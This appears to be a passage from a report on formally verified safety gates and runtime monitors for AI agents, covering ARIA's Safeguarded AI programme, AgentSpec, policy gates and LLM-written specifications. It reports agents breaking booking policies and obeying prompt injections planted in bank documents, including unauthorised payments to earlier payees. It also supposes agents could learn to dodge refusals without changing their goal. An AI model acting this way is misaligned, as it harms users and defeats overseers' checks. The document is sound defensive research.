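The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). When it began in 2024, it aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through a verified gatekeeper.

In November 2025, the agency dropped the part of the programme that would have trained specialized AI systems to use its tools. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that ordinary commercial models would probably soon have the skills the agency had planned to pay for. He had come to think it more likely than not that no applicant would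 be worth funding. The programme would instead widen its toolkit to cover software, hardware and other areas. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, had become director by May 2026, when a revised plan appeared. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that the money moved from machine learning to the toolkit came to £18 million. She also writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become "less likely", so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. Its first applications are in cybersecurity, and physical systems such as energy and transport are to follow as the tools mature.

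The agency says it shifted to software because AI progressed faster than it had planned for, cyberattacks are urgent, and results come sooner there. These reasons differ from the critics' long-held view that formal methods work best in software. There was also a strong precedent, since a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, had produced formally verified software that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter. The shift is weak evidence about whether world models for open environments are possible, because it postpones much of that test. It is better evidence about politics, because a gatekeeper protects people only if the developers of powerful AI agree to use one, and the leaders of the refocused programme have become less hopeful that they will do so in time.

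### When proofs become cheap

The precedents in software took years of expert labour, and Ammann notes that the effort has historically scaled poorly with system size. AI is changing this quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which had taken mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. Dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the computer-checked proof in 11 days, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026).

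A small program called a kernel checks every step of such a proof and rejects any proof that contains an error or a trick, so nobody has to trust the agents that wrote it. Dalrymple pointed out in the ARIA interview that this also makes proofs good training material for AI, because a kernel is harder for a model to cheat than a set of test cases.

Proofs that take less work to produce could relax some of the limits on size. A proof needn't go through every case if there is a general reason why the property holds, and AI can search for that reason. The polynomial that proved the inverted pendulum's guard safe is an example. Such a certificate is hard to find but much easier to check. Ammann plans to have AI search for certificates, including for power grids controlled by neural networks, and to keep the checker small.

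Better proof-writing probably helps the symbolic layer of a hybrid agent more than its neural part. Programs, circuits and reward machines have a structure that someone designed, and a proof can follow it. A trained network with billions of parameters may be unsafe, in which case there is no safety proof to find. Even if it is safe, the shortest explanation of why may be almost as long as the network itself.

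Fermat's theorem is also unusually easy to specify. Its statement fits on one line and involves whole numbers, addition and powers, so a reader can quickly confirm that the agents proved the right thing. The corresponding statement for an office robot would include the term "decoration", a floor plan, a limit on how fast visitors walk and a figure for the camera's accuracy. An 11-day proof of that statement would not reduce the uncertainty in any of those items.

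Ammann writes that "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Suppose a safety argument has a 5% chance of faulty reasoning, a 5% chance that the specification leaves out something important and a 5% chance that an assumption fails in use. If these are independent, the chance of at least one fault is about 14%. A machine-checked proof removes the faulty reasoning and reduces that chance to about 10%, but the proof checker can't examine the two remaining sources of error.

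A firewall that blocks everything would satisfy the rule that no message gets through without valid credentials, so the verified firewall's specification must also require it to let legitimate messages through. Even then, a thief with stolen credentials could get through without breaking the rule. Users would also need to know that the firewall they bought is the one in the proof. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware for this, and Ammann lists this problem among those that still need work.

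Human review then becomes the limiting step. If AI agents produce 1,000 verified components a day and a careful reviewer can judge 20 specifications a day, the project needs 50 reviewers. They would also have to do better than the participants in the signal temporal logic experiments, who often approved specifications that allowed their side to lose. Ammann's programme is funding tools that find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions and show them to people, much as PICK does for short formulas.

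These tools will use AI too, and the kernel can't check their choices. An AI that decides which edge cases a reviewer sees can affect which specification the reviewer approves. Ammann accepts that the benefits of AI assistance depend on how aligned and reliable the models are. The programme is still monitoring whether it can assume frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

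## Does the approach carry over to language-model agents?

Most of the agents discussed so far learned one task from a hand-written reward. A company that deploys a language-model agent starts with a network that has already picked up habits, and possibly goals, from a huge amount of text and several rounds of training. The company then adds written instructions and connects the network to tools such as email or a booking system. The company's rules played no part in the training, so any goal misgeneralization happened before anyone wrote them. The agent's actions are messages and tool calls instead of moves on a grid, and many of the relevant propositions are hard to define. A program can easily test whether a payment is over $100, but nobody has a formula for whether a message is misleading.

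Language-model agents often break rules that are written into their instructions. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) gave a fairly small open-weight model an airline's written policy and had it serve simulated customers. The model made 353 calls to tools that change bookings, and 66.3% of those calls broke at least one of the policy clauses that the researchers had encoded for checking.

Stating the rules formally in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow them either. *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2026) translates accounting rules into the input language of a logic solver and puts them in a financial agent's prompt. This raised the share of factually correct answers by 4.3 percentage points, to 94.7%. But no solver checks the answers, so the agent can still break any of the rules.

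### A rule that runs before each action

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) keeps the rules outside the model. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The trigger is an event, such as the agent being about to pour something. The check is a list of conditions that must all be true for the rule to apply. The enforcement can stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a fixed action or make the model reconsider.

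Suppose a user tells a simulated household robot to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. The language model plans five steps: find the mug, fill it, pick it up, find the laptop and pour. Only the last step triggers the software's rule about pouring. Before the robot pours, the software checks whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. The laptop isn't on the list, so the software stops the robot. Such a check takes about a millisecond, and this one rule prevented 96 of the dangerous test tasks.

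AgentSpec resembles a shield, but it needs no model of the environment. It blocks an action that breaks a rule without checking that a safe action will still be available later. That is enough for a robot holding a mug, which can stand still, but it would not be enough for the water tank, where the valve has to close several litres before the tank is full.

Without rules, the robot carried out between 0% and 79% of the dangerous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With handwritten rules, it carried out none. The rules also reduced the share of safe tasks it completed from 58.6% to 54.3%, a relative drop of about 7%.

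The results for an agent that writes and runs code include false alarms. Given 750 risky instructions, the agent tried to run 422 programs. The 58 programs in two of the categories didn't contain the flaw that the instruction asked for. The rules flagged 333 of the other 364, or 91%. On inspection, the researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless, so about one alarm in six was false. Of the 31 programs that the rules didn't flag, 22 were in a single category, code that leaks secrets through side channels. Every instruction in this test was risky, so the test doesn't measure how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a finding that formal monitors applied to recorded agent runs caught most attacks but also raised alarms in 29.3% of harmless runs.

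A rule about single actions can also miss harm that builds up over several. For example, an agent might read a confidential file, summarize it and email the summary, though each call looks ordinary on its own. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tests monitors that follow whole sequences of calls, and finds that their value depends as much on what the run's record contains as on what the specification language can express. If the record doesn't show that the summary came from the confidential file, no temporal formula can recover that fact.

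### Exact facts and matters of judgement

Rules work best when they refer to facts that a computer already stores. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) uses small Python checks on a tool's inputs and database contents. The gate that Yu and colleagues built takes its facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages, never from the model's claims. The sentence "the user has approved this transfer" in an email therefore doesn't count as approval, even if the model treats it as true.

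With this gate, the share of changes that broke the encoded clauses fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for airline bookings and from 30.8% to 6.9% in a simulated shop. The airline figure partly reflects inaction, since the gate refused 226 attempts and the number of changes that went through fell from 353 to 116. The agent still completed more airline tasks with the gate (47.6%) than without it (39.2%), and its success in the shop hardly changed. However, *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found no significant effect from its own gates on the same benchmark.

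Even exact facts leave room for interpretation. The airline's policy requires the customer to confirm a change before the agent makes it. If the agent lists two changes and the customer says "yes" once, it is unclear whether the second change needs another "yes". Yu and colleagues assume that it does, which gives their figure of 66.3%. If one "yes" covers both, the figure is 36.8%.

The gate also refused some legitimate requests. The policy forbids changes to basic-economy flights but lets basic-economy customers upgrade their cabin. Both requests go through the same tool, so the rule against changing flights blocked upgrades as well. The researchers' handwritten checking rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the gate with those rules could not reveal it.

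Other rules contain terms that a person or another model has to judge. *PL-Guard* (2026) must extract facts about a user's request and the model's reply from free text before it can apply logical rules to them. As with a camera's labels, the logic does not catch errors in these facts. *ToolGuardian* (2026) states that "determinism is not the same as correctness". *LEANGUARD* (2026) proves that its gate admits only permitted tool calls, but states that this guarantee is relative to the formal specification and to the inputs it trusts.

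Yu and colleagues' audit shows how a model can go wrong as a judge. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether individual tool calls broke the encoded clauses, and it agreed with their rule-based checker on only 51.6% of 159 calls. In 30 of the 77 disagreements, the records proved the model wrong. For example, it ruled that bookings made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour cancellation window. Another 43 were matters of interpretation, mostly about confirmations. The checker was wrong in three disagreements.

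Current models probably make fewer mistakes about cancellation windows. But the researchers could identify those mistakes only because the booking times were on record. No database records whether a message is misleading, so a judge's errors about that are much harder to find.

### Checking plans and answers

A system can also check a whole plan before anyone acts on it. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4 to write a plan and, separately, to translate the user's requirements into LTL. GPT-4 then translates each formula back into English, and the user ticks the ones that look right. GPT-4 also translates the plan into the model checker's language. The checker lists any broken rules, and GPT-4 gets up to three attempts at a valid plan. Users can use sliders to make some rules less strict.

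In one test scenario, a counsellor must escort three relatives to a room one at a time without leaving certain pairs alone together. The scenario suits a model checker well because it has few possible situations and each rule has a clear meaning. Twelve people tried the system and rated it significantly more useful and satisfying than the language model alone. When the researchers removed the step in which users correct the rules, five of the twelve gave up after at most two attempts. The ratings don't measure how often the approved plans were right.

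One of VeriPlan's published templates shows what can go wrong. It renders "There is a dinner party on Wednesday 6:00PM" as

always (Wednesday and 6:00 PM) implies eventually dinner party.

As in the conference-room rule, missing brackets leave the formula with almost no effect. With the brackets the researchers presumably intended, it requires a party at some point from Wednesday at six onwards, so a party on Friday would satisfy it. If GPT-4 translates the formula back into the original English sentence, the user will naturally tick it. Hiding the formula spares users the difficulty of reading a specification, but it also prevents them from seeing this mistake.

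*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues (a version by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues appeared in November 2025), describes a public Amazon Web Services system that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. The system uses language models to translate the policy into logical rules, which experts can inspect and test. Three models then translate each answer into the same logic. A solver tests whether the translations agree, and the system approves the answer only if they do and the answer follows from the policy.

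Their example is a park with a complicated price list. A pensioner with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a visit in the low season, and a chatbot wrongly says no. The visit costs $35.75 at the normal pensioner's discount, but the solver finds that buying $15 of park credit for $9 brings the total down to about $35.34, even though it reduces the discount. Two language models the researchers asked, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, accepted the chatbot's answer.

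The researchers report 99.4% "soundness", which is the share of all decisions that weren't wrong approvals. A system that rejected everything would score 100%. Their solver came fairly close to that, approving only 14.9% of the valid statements in the test. Of its 179 approvals, 10 (5.6%) were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge with time to reason, approved 55% of the valid statements, and 7.3% of its approvals were wrong. The solver has a clearer advantage on invalid statements, of which it approved 1.8% and the judge 8.8%. That lower rate could justify rejecting so many valid statements in a bank or hospital, where a wrong approval may do serious harm.

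### Language models as authors of specifications

All these systems require translating ordinary language into formal rules, which language models increasingly do. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules from a few examples. The rules caught 87% of the risky code and 96% of the dangerous robot tasks, and prevented five of eight traffic violations.

Some of the rules o1 wrote were too broad and others were too narrow. When told to prevent unsafe results from pouring liquids, it banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a houseplant. Its rule about misplacing lighted candles did not check whether the robot was holding one. When examples mentioned particular system files, its rules tended to protect those files and miss similar ones.

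Yu and colleagues measured how often such rules can't work. Their software has a language model extract rules from a policy five times and keeps the rules that win a majority vote across the runs. Before that vote, simple checks against the list of available tools found structural defects in 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% for the shop. The shop's policy requires authenticating the customer first, and the model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer logged in, including the two tools that log customers in. In a separate test without the checks or the vote, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could never have worked.

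A rule can pass these checks and still mean the opposite of the instruction it came from. The model turned an instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment into a rule against requesting payment while a bill is overdue. Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying recorded conversations, in which the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests from successful runs. But a replay can't reveal a missing rule, and more than half of the remaining violations in the shop fell under two clauses that the model had never turned into rules.

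*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) tests translation into LTL on 218,871 requirements from 13 fields, such as aerospace and medical devices. A three-billion-parameter network receives a requirement and a description of each proposition. It writes stilted English, such as "always, if p, then eventually q", which an ordinary program converts into LTL. The tool Spot then rejects any formula that is impossible to satisfy or impossible to violate, and repair software tries to fix the rejected formulas.

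About 86% of the outputs passed these tests, but only 27.8% matched the reference formula. Roughly two-thirds of the formulas that passed were therefore wrong. The most common mistake was to group the parts of a formula wrongly, as in these two versions:

(p until q) implies r

p until (q implies r)

Suppose p is "the robot waits", q is "a visitor arrives" and r is "the robot greets the visitor". "q implies r" is true while there is no visitor, so the second formula is satisfied immediately and the robot needn't wait. Spot accepts both formulas because each can be either satisfied or violated.

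The network's training also rewarded it for passing the tests. This reward depends only on the formula, so a network that answered every request with "eventually p" would get the full reward. Even so, this stage of training raised the share of correct formulas from 18.2% to 27.8%, probably because the network had already learned to translate from examples. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each given five examples, got about 15% right. Both models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

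Quansah and Bonnah count a translation as correct if exactly the same sequences of events satisfy it and a reference formula. Spot can check this exactly, but a match doesn't show that the translation captures what the requirement's writer meant. An and colleagues' comparison of three translations has a similar limit, because all three models can misinterpret a requirement in the same way. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses a parser to find contradictions and empty rules, but relies on another language model to check whether the rules match the meaning of the instructions.

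*FOL-Proof* (2026) allows for ambiguity by calling a translation faithful if it is equivalent to at least one acceptable human reading of the sentence. Both readings of the airline's confirmation rule could be faithful by that standard, but they differ on more than a quarter of the booking changes, so somebody at the airline still has to choose one.

Language models can also write reward machines, as in ARM-FM, where another model critiques each draft. Testing several drafts for exact equivalence could help too. Suppose the office staff ask for "coffee and the mail", and three models each write a reward machine. If one machine requires the coffee first and the others accept either order, the test will return the sequence "mail, coffee, office", and the staff can say whether it should earn the reward. If all three require the coffee first, the test will find no difference and miss the mistake.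 This mistake matters more in a reward machine than in a gate, because somebody may complain when a faulty gate refuses a legitimate request, while a robot trained with a faulty reward machine may simply learn to leave the mail until last.

### Do the rules reveal what the model is after?

An outer layer of rules arguably provides some evidence about a model's objectives, because each refusal records something the model tried to do. In 61% of the airline refusals, the customer had not confirmed the change, so the model evidently doesn't treat confirmation as a condition for acting. Yu and colleagues also tested the gate at a simulated bank, where attackers had planted instructions in documents that the agent would read. No attack achieved its goal, but the log shows that in 122 of 288 runs the agent tried to make the attacker's payment or set the attacker's password, a weakness that the bank's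 losses would not reveal.

The agent's behavior after a refusal could be even more informative. An agent that asks the customer for confirmation behaves as if it had overlooked the rule, while one that looks for another tool with the same effect behaves as if it wants the outcome despite the rule. Developers could test this by blocking one route to a result and leaving another open.

However, a refusal is compatible with many objectives. The airline agent may have forgotten the confirmation rule, read it loosely or been trained to finish tasks quickly. The gate can also hide differences between models. Without it, the first model broke the encoded clauses in 66.3% of its booking changes, and a second model, Llama 3.3, did so in 86.9%. With it, the two models looked much alike, completing 47.6% and 46.8% of their tasks without a violation.

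Unlike the goal list of a belief-desire-intention agent, a language model's plan is only text it has produced, and nothing in the network forces its later actions to follow that text. Reading the plan therefore isn't enough to verify the agent's objectives. VeriPlan can prove that a plan obeys the user's rules, but the proof doesn't cover an agent that departs from the plan.

As with a shield, a log without refusals is weak evidence about the agent's objective. The gate reports which rule the agent has broken, so an agent could learn to avoid refusals without changing its objective. The rules also have gaps. The bank's policy allows payments to anyone the customer has paid before. In 11 of 140 runs, Llama 3.3 followed planted instructions to send money but sent it to previous payees, for a total of $41,250. In one of those runs, the customer had only asked a question, and the agent made four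 payments of $10,000. The gate allowed all these payments, so they don't appear in its log of refusals.
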